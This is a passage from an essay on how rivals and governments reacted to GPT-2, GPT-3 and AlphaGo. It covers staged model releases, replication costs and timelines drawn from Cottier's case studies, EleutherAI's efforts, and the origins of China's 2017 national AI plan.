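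OpenAI released a version with 355 million parameters in May and one with 774 million in August, watching how people used each before publishing the next. The full model, with 1.5 billion, followed on 5 November. By then OpenAI had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no case of anyone doing it. Researchers at Cornell University had found that readers rated the full model's text only slightly more credible than the August version's, at 6.91 out of 10 against 6.72. Misuse was possible, since a team at the Middlebury Institute had trained GPT-2 further to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. But other developers had already released larger models, and the senior employee told Shevlane that the spread of similar models contributed to the decision.

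### How much attention it got

The day after the announcement, Howard's *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) described wide media discussion and a mixture of amazement and concern. In November, The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) still assumed that readers remembered the story. These are impressions, not counts, so they cannot show how GPT-2's coverage compared with Sputnik's.

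*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's own report on the episode, provides some indirect evidence of how long the attention lasted. The team monitored online forums with a history of spreading disinformation, found people talking about misusing GPT-2, and attributed this to the press coverage. The talk had declined by mid-May, three months after the announcement.

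When an American laboratory announced GPT-2, it warned the whole world about a kind of forgery. No country had lost a contest, so newspaper readers had no reason to conclude that theirs had fallen behind.

### Whether the warning was sincere

Many academics thought OpenAI was advertising. Packt Hub reproduces a tweet in which the AI researcher Anima Anandkumar accused the company of hype, spreading fear and obstructing reproducible science. Another researcher, Mark Riedl, called GPT-2 good work but argued that withholding it inflated its reputation, stopped others from checking it and let OpenAI talk about saving the world. According to Howard, the academic reaction was largely negative, and a common complaint was that GPT-2 was nothing special and did not deserve the coverage.

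The scores partly supported the complaint. On one test of predicting Wikipedia text, GPT-2 lowered the record perplexity from 18.3 to 17.5, and a researcher joked on Twitter that 0.8 must be the difference between safe and dangerous. That score is weak evidence of whether a model can write a coherent page, the ability that worried OpenAI. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision on the grounds that developers should consider how people might misuse what they release.

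Shevlane's interviews suggest that OpenAI's staff had more than one motive. The senior employee feared misuse but also called withholding the model "a symbolic thing". He thought researchers needed to practise caution while it still seemed like a joke, so that they would be ready when it mattered. He also said the staff had expected a bad reception. These recollections come from people with reputations to protect, but they are more specific than the accusation of a publicity stunt. A company can also sincerely believe a warning that brings it attention.

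Shevlane argues that such a warning will nearly always look like self-promotion, because saying that a model has a dangerous new ability also implies that its developers have made a breakthrough, and academics already felt that company laboratories took too much of the credit. For the shock view, it matters more whether people believe the warning than whether it is sincere. An official who asked a university expert about GPT-2 in February 2019 might well have heard that it was ordinary work with an alarming press release. The announcement drew attention to the result but also prompted experts to play it down, which would have lowered q in the rule set out earlier.

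Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director in 2019, wrote in *Import AI 375* (2024) that the company had used GPT-2 to make "some very confident claims". *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes Clark's comparison with financial traders, who can be right about what will happen but wrong about when.

### Who built their own

The publicity did make some people want the model, and several of them were students. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, told Shevlane that OpenAI had turned GPT-2 into "a myth", which made copying it more attractive to someone who thought of himself as a hacker. He spent about 200 hours on the copy, using free computing from Google that he valued at about $43,000. In June 2019 he promised in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* to publish the result on 1 July unless someone convinced him not to.

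Clark called Leahy and explained the risks of disinformation, but didn't quite persuade him. A researcher at MIRI then argued that GPT-2 itself would do little harm, but that the field needed a habit of caution before more dangerous systems arrived. Leahy changed his mind at once and kept his model private. It later turned out to be much weaker than GPT-2.

On 22 August 2019, two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released a model the same size as the full GPT-2, more than two months before OpenAI released the original. They adapted the code of GROVER, a model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues put the cost of training the model at about $50,000 of cloud computing and stress that the two students had never worked on language models before. Gokaslan told Shevlane that the whole project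 used $500,000 worth of free computing because they trained ten models, the first of which turned out to be the best. He thought a patient person could train one for under $10,000. The students also rebuilt GPT-2's training data, and in 2023 people were still downloading their version of the data almost 500,000 times a month, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023).

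Google had a commercial reason to help. Gokaslan said the company wanted researchers to publish papers on large models trained on its chips, which competed with Nvidia's. But the team that lent the chips asked the students to release their model quietly, because it did not want headlines about Google handing out dangerous computing power.

Nvidia answered in August 2019 with Megatron-LM, a model like GPT-2 with 8.3 billion parameters. It published the code for dividing such a model among many of its chips, but not the trained model. Other laboratories later reused the code for models of GPT-3's size. In February 2020 Microsoft announced Turing-NLG, which was eleven times the size of GPT-2. The table lists these and other models that Shevlane describes.

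| Date | Developer | Parameters | Trained model made public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | Leahy | 1.5 billion | No |
| June 2019 | Facebook and Harvard University | 1.4 billion | No |
| August 2019 | Gokaslan and Cohen | 1.5 billion | Yes |
| August 2019 | Nvidia | 8.3 billion | No, only the code |
| September 2019 | Salesforce | 1.6 billion | Yes |
| January 2020 | Google | 2.6 billion | No |
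| February 2020 | Microsoft | 17 billion | No |

The response from companies to GPT-2 was therefore not muted, although it is unclear how much of this activity GPT-2 caused. Google's blog post of January 2019 shows that laboratories were already working towards longer and more realistic text.

The warning had a clearer effect on what companies published. The senior OpenAI employee told Shevlane that Nvidia held back its model to avoid bad press and that Microsoft did so because of concern about machine-written text. AI21, an Israeli company, thought people were exaggerating the danger of fake news but still followed OpenAI's release schedule out of respect for the people who worked there. This partly supports Yudkowsky's argument about fire alarms, since OpenAI faced a social penalty for acting first and other companies then found it easier to hold models back.

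The evidence from China is thin. In their accounts of how WuDao began, neither Tang nor Huang names GPT-2 as the event that prompted BAAI to start work.

### What governments did

The clearest official response was the House Intelligence Committee's hearing on manipulated media and national security on 13 June 2019, at which OpenAI testified. Sixteen members attended. In written testimony, Clark (2019) described machine-written text as one kind of fake media, along with images, video and audio. He also told the members that AI could imitate a person's writing online (The Register, 2019).

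GPT-2 was probably not the main reason for the members' interest. According to the Associated Press' *'Deepfakes' called new election threat, with no easy fix* (2019), they were still thinking about a crudely altered video of Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House. Fake footage of Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had spread on Instagram the day before. The chairman, Adam Schiff, did begin his opening statement with written forgeries, recalling his fear in 2016 that Russia would mix forged documents with the ones it had stolen and leaked (Schiff, 2019). He was thinking of an attack on an election, and GPT-2 mattered to that discussion as a possible weapon.

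Other officials heard about GPT-2 in less public settings. Solaiman and colleagues mention discussions with policymakers in defence and intelligence, and a talk by Clark at the Global Engagement Center, the State Department's office for countering foreign propaganda. They also knew of "several governments" that had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models, but did not name them or explain what the experiments were for. Such experiments show more interest than a hearing does, but they are weak evidence of a national effort because an official could download the smaller versions for free.

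President Trump signed his executive order on American leadership in AI on 11 February 2019, three days before OpenAI announced GPT-2, so it cannot have been a response to the model. The hearing, the talks and the experiments did not commit any government to a strategy or a budget. A government citing GPT-2 as its reason for a funding decision would be far better evidence of a state response.

### Too small a shock or the wrong kind

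These responses matched OpenAI's warning that machines might soon produce convincing fakes in bulk, and its request that governments monitor the technology. People who took this seriously discussed elections, built detectors and argued about what researchers should publish. A government worried about fake text needs a way to recognise it and perhaps a law against it, but has little reason to want its own generator unless it plans to spread propaganda.

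GPT-2 was also hardly worth owning. Two students could copy it for $50,000, so a lack of means cannot explain why a large state did not. But a capability that anyone can copy gives no state an advantage, and after November 2019 the full model was free. In the rule, both C and the gain from a national programme to build such a model were tiny. A much larger successor would be more valuable, but an official would have wanted one only if they expected the abilities to keep growing. OpenAI had suggested in its announcement that they would, but the public argument was about fake news and openness. Publicity could therefore bring GPT-2 to an official's attention without changing their mind about scaling.

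The shock may have been too small. Interest in misuse faded within months on the forums that OpenAI monitored, and the predicted harm had not appeared by the end of the year. If size was the problem, more publicity for the same warning would have led some governments to build language models. But more publicity for a warning about fakes would only have led to more hearings on the subject if the shock was of the wrong kind.

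The June hearing slightly favours the second explanation. Fake video was more vivid than fake text, and the Pelosi clip targeted a powerful politician, yet according to the Associated Press the members heard about how hard it is to combat fakes. But this was one hearing in one country, and the United States had little reason to want to catch up because the leading laboratory was already American.

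Comparing events would give better evidence. If misuse scares with several times GPT-2's press coverage led states to build the technology being misused, GPT-2 probably received too little coverage to provoke them. If states instead started programmes after results that received no more coverage than GPT-2 but showed a foreign rival ahead, what the news showed mattered more than how widely it was covered. Government briefing papers from 2019, especially from outside the United States, could also help. They might show that news of GPT-2 never reached senior officials, which would suggest too little publicity, or that it reached them and they passed it to the people who dealt with disinformation.

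Britain's response to Japan's Fifth Generation project is close to a test of whether a foreign rival's publicity alone can provoke a government. But Japan was also a formidable industrial competitor in 1982, so Britain may have been reacting to more than the announcement.

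## GPT-3 and rival laboratories: disbelief or lack of means

GPT-3 took far more computing power to train than GPT-2, and few organisations could have matched it in 2020. A firm that did nothing may have doubted the result, or believed it but lacked the means to act. Timing helps to distinguish the two. A rich firm that had doubted GPT-3 should have caught up quickly once it changed its mind, while a group that believed the result but lacked money should have started at once and then stalled.

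### Nine case studies

The most thorough evidence is in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies that Ben Cottier published in 2022. He examined nine models, including GPT-3, and estimated when each developer finished training, what it spent and how many people it needed. Seven of the nine are "GPT-3-like", meaning that they predict text, use all their parameters at once and took at least 10^23 FLOP to train. PanGu-α and GPT-NeoX-20B did not meet this definition, but he included them as informative attempts. He also surveyed other models up to September 2022, found 13 in all that met the definition, and questioned several people who had worked on large models. Many of his figures are best guesses, given with ranges that he thinks have a 90% chance of containing the true value.

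Cottier distinguishes several ways in which a rival can obtain a model like GPT-3. Three of them matter here:

- **Open publication.** The developers make the trained model, or the code or data behind it, available to the public.
- **Replication.** Another team trains a model of identical design from scratch and comes within 2% of the original's performance on the same tests.
- **Incremental research.** A team makes a fairly small change to an existing method and gets a comparable or better result.

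Almost nobody tried to replicate GPT-3. Cottier counts nine GPT-3-like models built before anyone completed a replication, all of them incremental research. Researchers get more credit for something new than for a copy, so firms built larger models or models in other languages. Counting only replications therefore makes rivals look slower than they were.

### Seven months and twenty-three months

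The quickest rival was DeepMind, which finished training Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, in December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. Gopher took about 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly twice GPT-3's total, and Cottier is 90% confident that it was the first language model to outperform GPT-3.

DeepMind's final training run for Gopher lasted 920 hours, in November and December 2020, but outsiders learned of the model only when DeepMind published it a year later. When Gwern concluded in late October 2020 that DeepMind lacked conviction, the laboratory was weeks from starting that run. Cottier estimates that DeepMind could have published nine months sooner and that OpenAI could have published GPT-3 four months sooner. Both laboratories seem to have waited partly to delay wide access to a powerful model.

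Meta completed the first deliberate replication of GPT-3, OPT-175B, and released it to approved researchers in May 2022, 23 months after the GPT-3 paper. It scored about 2% below GPT-3 on average across 14 tests, which only just meets Cottier's definition of a replication. In January 2023 he added that OPT-175B was very likely significantly worse than GPT-3 overall.

The 23 months are a poor measure of how hard the job was, because most of them passed before Meta's project began. Cottier estimates that the project took 78 days from its start to the finished model, including 33 days of training, and that publication followed about four months later. On those figures, Meta began in the autumn of 2021, well over a year after the GPT-3 paper.

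### What it cost to match GPT-3

Cottier's estimates for the two models, with 90% intervals in brackets, are as follows.

| | GPT-3 (May 2020) | OPT-175B (May 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All compute, including trials and failed runs | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

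Gwern's figure of about $5 million for GPT-3 is at the bottom of Cottier's interval for the final training run. The larger total better indicates what a rival would have had to spend in 2020, because a team new to models of this size also has to pay for its mistakes. Cottier assumed that the total is about three times the cost of the final run (interval 2 to 5), based on his judgement and one expert's opinion. Even so, $49 million is close to the $44 million that Google had paid for the three-person AlexNet company.

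The price fell about sevenfold in two years, mainly because of better chips. OpenAI used Nvidia's V100 processor, while Meta used its successor, the A100, which can be up to six times as efficient for this work. Free software also helped, especially Nvidia's Megatron-LM code. A firm that believed in scaling could therefore have had good reason to wait, unless it thought being early was worth tens of millions of dollars.

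Skill can replace some of the money. Cottier expresses this with a simple formula:

B = K × Q × P × D / U

B is the total compute budget, Q is the compute used in the final run, and P is the list price of a unit of compute. D is the fraction of that price the developer pays, and U is the fraction of the chips' top speed the developer achieves. K is total compute divided by the compute used in the final run.

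For a model of GPT-3's size on Google's cloud service in 2022, Q × P comes to about $0.82 million. A leading laboratory that owned its chips (D = 0.3), ran them at half their top speed (U = 0.5) and used as much compute for trials as for the final run (K = 2) would need about $1 million. A less practised team that rented chips at a modest discount (D = 0.63), reached 30% of top speed (U = 0.3) and used five times the final run's compute in total (K = 5) would need about $8.6 million for the same model.

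Cottier is more cautious in his own summary. He thinks that only the top three to seven laboratories could have replicated GPT-3 by May 2022 with $2 million, but that $10 million would have been enough for about four people with two years' combined experience of large models. He is 70% confident that this is roughly right.

### Why compute comes first and expertise second

Cottier ranks access to compute as the main obstacle for developers in general. In the average project he modelled, compute cost 16 times as much as salaries (interval 3 to 81) and about 31 times as much as collecting GPT-3's raw training text. Developers had the ideas they needed after May 2020, because the GPT-3 paper described the method and nobody needed a major new algorithm.

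He ranks engineering expertise second. Training a model across hundreds of processors is a different skill from designing one, and several specialists told him that universities struggle to hire people with that skill. Every team that clearly succeeded had at least ten members. BLOOM, the model trained on a French public computer, may be an exception because so many outside volunteers contributed.

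The salary comparison probably understates this second obstacle because it covers only what engineers are paid once hired. A government or university may be unable to recruit them at any salary it is allowed to offer. Cottier acknowledges that his model leaves out the cost of finding good enough people.

He reached a different conclusion about Google and DeepMind, which already had the chips, data and engineers. They seemed to lack the insight that models like GPT-3 would be so useful and that the gains from scaling were so predictable. Compute was thus the main obstacle for most would-be rivals, but not for the two best placed to respond.

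### How far ahead of schedule GPT-3 was

If conviction was scarce, GPT-3 should have come as a surprise. Cottier estimates that it appeared 11 months earlier than experts would have expected just beforehand, with an interval of 5 to 17 months. He combined three estimates:

1. **The average trend, 25 months early.** He took Epoch AI's records of training compute, left out GPT-3, and extended the trend lines until they reached GPT-3's total. He used five versions of the trend, which put GPT-3 between 9 and 75 months early, and took a weighted average.
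2. **The upper edge of the trend, 2 months early.** Language models with ten times the compute of the average trend were common. He therefore looked for the date when the trend would reach a tenth of GPT-3's compute, which was late July 2020.
3. **One researcher's opinion, 12 months early.** Someone who had trained large models at an AI safety laboratory said that GPT-3 probably pushed other laboratories towards scaling "about a year earlier" than otherwise.

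He gave these weights of 30%, 50% and 20%, so the weighted average is 0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12, or about 11 months.

Each estimate has a serious weakness. The average trend predicts when a typical model will reach a given size, but GPT-3 was meant to be the largest, so it was bound to look early. The upper-edge estimate corrects for this, but Cottier judged the usual distance from the trend by eye. The researcher's remark was offhand and was about GPT-3's effect on other laboratories, not about when people had expected such a model.

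The result also depends heavily on the weights. Swapping the weights on the two trend estimates raises it from 11 months to about 15, while dropping the average trend lowers it to about 5. Cottier warns that the interval should probably be wider, since both trend estimates use the same data. The estimates measure only how much compute OpenAI used. They support the claim that OpenAI was unusually willing to pay for a large model, but they can't show whether its rivals doubted that such a model would work.

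### When people noticed

OpenAI had tried to keep the GPT-3 paper from attracting attention. Shevlane found that the company wrote it to avoid hype, and a staff member told him it had also held the paper back for months. Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1–2% of their eventual peak from 28 May until 11 July 2020, then rose sharply and peaked between 19 and 25 July, after users with access to the API began posting what the model could do.

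Twitter activity followed the same pattern. Shevlane counted almost no posts about GPT-3 on 12 July and about 900 every three hours around 20 July. The most popular ones showed it writing working code. GPT-3 made up a larger share of Google searches in China than in any other country, and the United States ranked 17th. But China blocks Google, so its users there are unlikely to be typical.

Cottier ranks this publicity as the factor that most sped up the development of similar models, ahead of donated compute and free software. He is much less sure that it changed the leading laboratories' plans. The publicity surged seven weeks after the paper came out, and by then any specialist at Google or DeepMind could have read it.

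### What moved DeepMind and Google

Cottier's best guess is that GPT-3 brought forward language-model scaling at both DeepMind and Google by six months, with an interval of 1 to 18 months. He started from the 11-month estimate, so his figure does not independently support it. He lowered the estimate because a former Google engineer had not found GPT-3 surprising and because interest in large language models had been growing since 2018. He widened the interval because he knew almost nothing about either laboratory's plans. He also could not tell whether the effect came from inside knowledge, the paper or the later publicity.

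The best testimony about DeepMind comes from Geoffrey Irving, the last-named author of the Gopher paper. He joined from OpenAI in October 2019 and told Cottier that DeepMind began scaling up language models soon afterwards, for research on aligning AI systems with what people want. He said GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". So some people at DeepMind already wanted a large model before the GPT-3 paper appeared, and GPT-3 helped win over the rest of the organisation. Irving may have brought some of their confidence with him from OpenAI.

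This account fits the speed of the work. Seven months is a short time to prepare and train a model larger than GPT-3, and that speed would be hard to explain if everyone at DeepMind had disbelieved in scaling in June 2020. Gwern's description of DeepMind's leaders could still be right, because a small group can favour scaling while the leaders withhold the large budget it needs.

Google was slower, taking 18 months to surpass GPT-3 by Cottier's estimate. It had trained a language model with 137 billion parameters by September 2021, but that model was probably weaker than GPT-3. The first clearly better model that Google published was PaLM, which it announced in April 2022 and which had 540 billion parameters. Iulia Turc, the former Google engineer, told Cottier that laboratories like Google "clearly had the resources" even before OpenAI did, but that it was unclear whether such a model would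 have been a priority.

Low priority doesn't necessarily mean disbelief. Turc also said that managers worried about generative models falling into the wrong hands and that Google was very sceptical of using them even in its own products. Under the rule set out earlier, those concerns would make V low, whether or not q was also low.

### EleutherAI, a rival without hardware

EleutherAI, a volunteer group that met on the chat service Discord, was at the other extreme. Connor Leahy, who had copied GPT-2 as a student, founded it in July 2020 with Sid Black and Leo Gao to replicate GPT-3 in the open, as EleutherAI recounts. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022), in *EleutherAI*, describe the early members as mostly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. Its members believed in scaling. In a joking history of its first year, EleutherAI (2021) recalled that "the entire ML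 world is unimpressed" by GPT-3, apart from a small group of nerds holding out against the "scaling-deniers".

EleutherAI began on processors that Google lent to researchers, which were not enough for a model of GPT-3's size. In January 2021 the group announced that CoreWeave, a cloud computing company that wanted to test its hardware, would supply the processors for free. In return, EleutherAI would publish the model, try to make a smaller version that was cheaper to run, and thank the company "very loudly". By the middle of that year the volunteers had code that could train a model with 175 billion parameters, but they had to wait because of a worldwide chip shortage.

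EleutherAI eventually trained GPT-NeoX-20B, with 20 billion parameters, and released it in February 2022. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) reports that the group used 96 of Nvidia's A100 processors, each doing about 1.17 × 10^14 operations a second. At that rate, the 3.1 × 10^23 operations used to train GPT-3 would have taken about 320 days without interruption. The group couldn't afford to run some of the comparison tests on GPT-3 through OpenAI's API.

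OpenAI's paper also helped EleutherAI, a poorly funded rival, choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each correction changes the model's parameters. Testing many values at full size is too expensive, so Black and colleagues took a value between those OpenAI had published for its models with 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. Cottier guesses that borrowing OpenAI's settings saved the project about two weeks (interval zero to six). He thinks access to GPT-3's training code would have saved another two months (interval one to six). These are modest savings for a project that lasted a year and a half and ended with a model about a ninth of GPT-3's size. Wiener had expected quick imitation where able people and laboratories were both already available, but EleutherAI had the people without the laboratories.

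Black told Cottier there was a 40–50% chance that the team had the skill to replicate GPT-3 and lacked only the compute. Cottier thought this was probably overconfident, since nobody on the team had yet faced the problems that appear at full size. Organisation was also difficult. Phang and colleagues write that volunteers lost interest or delivered work late or not at all.

EleutherAI never trained a full-sized GPT-3, which its members describe as partly a choice. In its second history, the group explains that it had trained large models only because researchers needed access to them. By the end of 2022 other developers had released several, the largest as big as GPT-3, so the members felt free to study how such models work and how to make them safe. Leahy and Black had left to found Conjecture, an AI safety company. In the same history, the group says, half in jest, that Leahy wanted an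 organisation where staff would not share hazardous information.

The account is credible, but it describes a decision made after the original plan had stalled. In 2021 EleutherAI still intended to build the full model, had the code for it and was waiting for chips. EleutherAI also admits that doing cutting-edge research on top of a forty-hour job was unsustainable for most contributors. The group first lacked the means, and its members then lost their main reason to continue once others were giving such models away.

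### Which rivals lacked what

AI21, the Israeli company that had followed OpenAI's release schedule for GPT-2, was much smaller than Google. It had reportedly raised $34.5 million when it announced Jurassic-1-Jumbo, a model with 178 billion parameters, in August 2021. Cottier estimates that it finished training the model about a year after the GPT-3 paper. AI21 sold access to language models, so it had a strong reason to spend a large share of its capital on one. If a start-up could do this in about a year, a shortage of money or chips is unlikely to explain Google's slower progress.

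Meta could also have afforded to replicate GPT-3 in 2020. When it later decided to do so, a core team of 11 people produced the model in less than three months, though the work had become easier by then.

Universities, volunteers and very small companies lacked the means. Cottier is 85% confident that none of them, and no state laboratory, built a publicly known GPT-3-like model alone in the two years after the GPT-3 paper. Companies with more than $10 million and a serious interest in AI research built all the known models, sometimes together with universities or state bodies. In the cases he studied, governments acted only as sponsors, as in France and China. He thinks this suggests that states would rather fund a team that already has the skills than assemble their own. He had no way of detecting secret projects.

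Google and DeepMind very likely had the means to answer GPT-3 in 2020, since DeepMind did so within months and Turc said the same of Google. Compute very likely held EleutherAI back, although a lack of skill and organisation might have stopped it later. The claim that the rich laboratories lacked conviction is only moderately well supported, because it depends heavily on a few people's recollections. In DeepMind's case, it fits the organisation as a whole better than the team that built Gopher.

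Cottier studied models that developers built and announced, so his method would also miss any firm that considered building one and decided against it. Minutes of the meeting where the firm decided could show whether its executives doubted the GPT-3 results, saw no profit in them or thought the price too high.

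## AlphaGo and whether a public defeat set off state programmes

AlphaGo is the usual example of an AI result that prompted governments to act. In March 2016 the program, built by Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go by four games to one. In May 2017 it won all three games against Ke Jie of China, then the world's best player. South Korea announced an AI fund within days of the first match, and China published a national AI plan within two months of the second. AlexNet had shown in 2012 that the underlying method worked, but it drew no such reaction. The only difference may have been that millions of people watched AlphaGo win.

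### The matches and the claim about Sputnik

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines. The game has more possible positions than the known universe has atoms, so no computer can check them all. *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0* (Pan, 2016) describes AlphaGo as combining a "policy" network, which proposes promising moves, with a "value" network, which estimates who is winning, and a search through likely continuations. It improved by playing against itself. Quartz reports that in 2014 experts had expected such a victory to take another decade, so AlphaGo's win came much sooner than they had predicted.

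The Chinese invented Go more than 2,500 years ago, and in ancient China it was one of four arts that a scholar had to master. Kai-Fu Lee writes that 280 million Chinese viewers watched the 2016 match, while most Americans barely noticed it. He calls AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik Moment" for AI, though he concedes that the excitement did not quite rival America's reaction to Sputnik. By his account, China caught AI fever overnight in 2016, and the government issued its AI plan less than two months after Ke Jie resigned his last game against AlphaGo. The Council on Foreign Relations has published a stronger version, in which China learned from AlphaGo that AI would decide future economic and military superiority and that the country was behind.

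The State Council, China's cabinet, published the plan on 20 July 2017. DigiChina's translation gives these targets.

| Year | Goal | Output of the core AI industry | Output of related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep pace with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Lead the world in some technologies and applications | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
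| 2030 | Become the world's primary centre of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion) | Over 10 trillion yuan |

*Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018) cites an estimate of about 15 billion yuan for the core industry in 2017, so the first target meant tenfold growth in three years. But the figures measure company sales and don't commit the state to any spending. In his section of *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), Rogier Creemers describes the plan as "not a moonshot" and compares it to a list for Santa, with little on how to reach the goals beyond spending money. On the ladder of responses, the plan is a strategy paper, though with a large state research project attached.

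### What the people involved said

Two unnamed professors who had advised the government on AI told the *New York Times* in July 2017 that the matches had influenced the plan. They were well placed to know, since they had helped to shape it. Three later accounts all draw on this interview, but they differ in how much influence they describe. Quartz said the defeats "played a role" in China's ambitions, while the version carried by CNAS (2017) said the games "galvanized" politicians into investing. Ding writes that the professors spoke of a "Sputnik moment" that made officials immediately reconsider their strategy. None of the three accounts separates the effect of the 2016 match from that of the 2017 match.

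In public, officials gave a different account of the plan's origins. At a State Council Information Office (2017) briefing the day after the plan was published, Li Meng, the vice-minister of science and technology, traced it to a proposal that the engineer Xu Kuangdi and other members of China's national academies had made in July 2016. He said the leadership had quickly adopted the proposal. He did not mention AlphaGo, and when a reporter asked about challenging American dominance, he replied that the plan was not meant to challenge any country.

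That omission is weak evidence, because the government had a reason to avoid the subject. It had blocked live coverage of Ke Jie's defeat, according to Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017). The blackout also makes Sputnik a poor comparison, because after Sputnik Congress and the press pushed a reluctant president to act. Chinese officials did watch Ke Jie's first game in person, according to Fortune's *Google AI Just Beat a Chinese Master in the Ancient Game of* (2017). If his defeat influenced policy, it probably did so mainly through officials' own reactions rather than public pressure.

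Pan Yunhe, who led the study behind the 2016 proposal, published his case for a national programme late that year. He wrote that AlphaGo had shocked much of the media and drawn a new wave of attention to AI. But he listed it among several signs of progress, including Google's purchase of Geoffrey Hinton's company, made up of the AlexNet team. Pan gave most weight to the spread of the internet, sensors and data, and to demand from cities, hospitals and factories. The auction of Hinton's company had evidently impressed at least one influential Chinese adviser, though he took years to turn it into a policy proposal.

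### What was under way before the matches

The best evidence on timing comes from slides that Wu Fei (2019), a computer scientist at Zhejiang University, prepared for a meeting on research grants. The slides trace the plan's origins almost month by month. The table combines his dates with those from Ding, DigiChina and a notice Fudan University published at the time.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2015 | Xu Kuangdi, Pan Yunhe and a third senior engineer, Zhou Ji, discuss "AI 2.0" |
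| 21 December 2015 | The Chinese Academy of Engineering approves a study of AI 2.0 under Pan |
| 9–15 March 2016 | **AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol** |
| 22 March 2016 | The study group holds its opening meeting and decides to propose a national programme |
| Mid-May 2016 | The group submits its proposal |
| 17 July 2016 | The group hears the leadership's instructions on the proposal |
| 1 September 2016 | An expert committee meets to plan a strategy up to 2030 |
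| October 2016 | The White House publishes its AI reports |
| February 2017 | China adds AI to its list of "megaprojects", large state research programmes |
| 23 May 2017 | **AlphaGo wins its first game against Ke Jie** |
| 8 July 2017 | The State Council completes the plan |

Ke Jie's defeat cannot have set off the plan. When he lost, experts had been working on a strategy for almost nine months, and AI already had megaproject status. The State Council finished the document about six weeks after the match, and Wu's slides list three high-level bodies that reviewed it before publication, ending with the Politburo's Standing Committee. Kai-Fu Lee's gap of "less than two months" between the match and the plan is accurate, but the two events had little to do with each other.

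Lee Sedol's defeat is a more plausible trigger. The academy had already approved the study eleven weeks before the match. But a study only gives advice, and a week after the last game the group decided to ask for a national programme. Wu gives a different reason for that decision. Leaders had urged the group to "lay eggs along the way", or produce useful results before the research was complete. He doesn't connect this advice with AlphaGo.

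The group sent its main recommendation to the government almost two years before the study formally ended in April 2018, and the State Council published a national plan nine months before the end. That haste is the best sign that something in early 2016 sped the process up. AlphaGo is the obvious explanation, but the leaders might have given the same advice anyway.

Wu gave his account in retrospect, in 2019, and worked at Pan's university, so he had some reason to give the project an early and orderly origin. Independent sources support the later dates. Fudan University's *Dean Feng was elected as the expert of the compilation group* (2016) records the September meeting and the science ministry's earlier request that the academy draw up the strategy. Li Meng, like Wu, says the leadership had taken up the proposal by July 2016.

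The September notice shows that the ministry had commissioned a strategy up to 2030 before the White House reports of October 2016 came out, so those reports cannot have started the Chinese plan. They may well have influenced its content. Some analysts, Ding reports, noticed similarities between the plan and the American reports, and Chinese internet searches for AI rose sharply when the first report was published. Li Meng told reporters that the drafters had studied other countries' AI plans and the large foreign companies, and had been most struck by the importance those companies attached to talent.

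### The reasons in the plan itself

The State Council gives its reasons for acting in the plan's opening pages. It says that AI has become "a new focus of international competition", that the major developed countries are drawing up strategies for it, and that China's economy needs a new source of growth. In the Council's view, AI could also help with an ageing population and pressure on the environment and public services, and help the authorities maintain "social stability". The Council also worries about lost jobs, privacy and other risks.

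Neither these reasons nor the goals that follow mention AlphaGo or Go. This omission proves little, because a cabinet would hardly cite a board game to justify a thirteen-year economic strategy, even if the game had caught its members' attention. The Council's admissions of weakness are more informative. It wrote that China lacked major original results in basic theory, algorithms and advanced chips, which is consistent with the claim that China learned from AlphaGo that it was behind. But the Council also claimed that China led the world in speech and image recognition and ranked second in AI papers and patents. An official who believed this had a strong reason to invest whether or not AlphaGo had won.

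### Ding's reading and Kai-Fu Lee's

Ding argues that the plan formalised work already in progress and signalled that AI was now a national priority. Ministries had issued several related plans, and the city of Tianjin had announced a $5 billion AI fund a month earlier. Laskai, in *Beijing's AI Strategy*, agrees that officials probably knew AI was a priority by then. He sees the plan partly as an attempt by the Ministry of Science and Technology to regain control of AI from other ministries and the academies. Creemers and colleagues also see the ministry as in decline and trying to stay relevant. This rivalry would have given the ministry a reason to want a national plan even if AlphaGo had lost.

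But most of the initiatives that Ding lists came after Lee Sedol's defeat. The robotics plan dates from April 2016. The three-year plan for AI, which China Daily's *China unveils three-year program for artificial intelligence growth* (2016) attributes to four agencies, came out in May, ten weeks after the match. CSET's translation, *“Internet+” Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*, calls it one of China's earliest national strategies for the AI industry. Ding's list is thus good evidence that Chinese AI policy began before the 2017 plan, but it does not rule out that AlphaGo set it off.

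Earlier documents make it unlikely that AlphaGo's victory set off China's state AI programmes. New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018) lists a manufacturing strategy of May 2015 that covers robotics and semiconductors, and the "Internet Plus" policy of July 2015, which already aimed to build up leading AI companies. The three-year plan of 2016 was part of Internet Plus, as its title shows. Ding also reports that the Chinese military increased its investment in AI after the Pentagon announced a new technology strategy in 2014.

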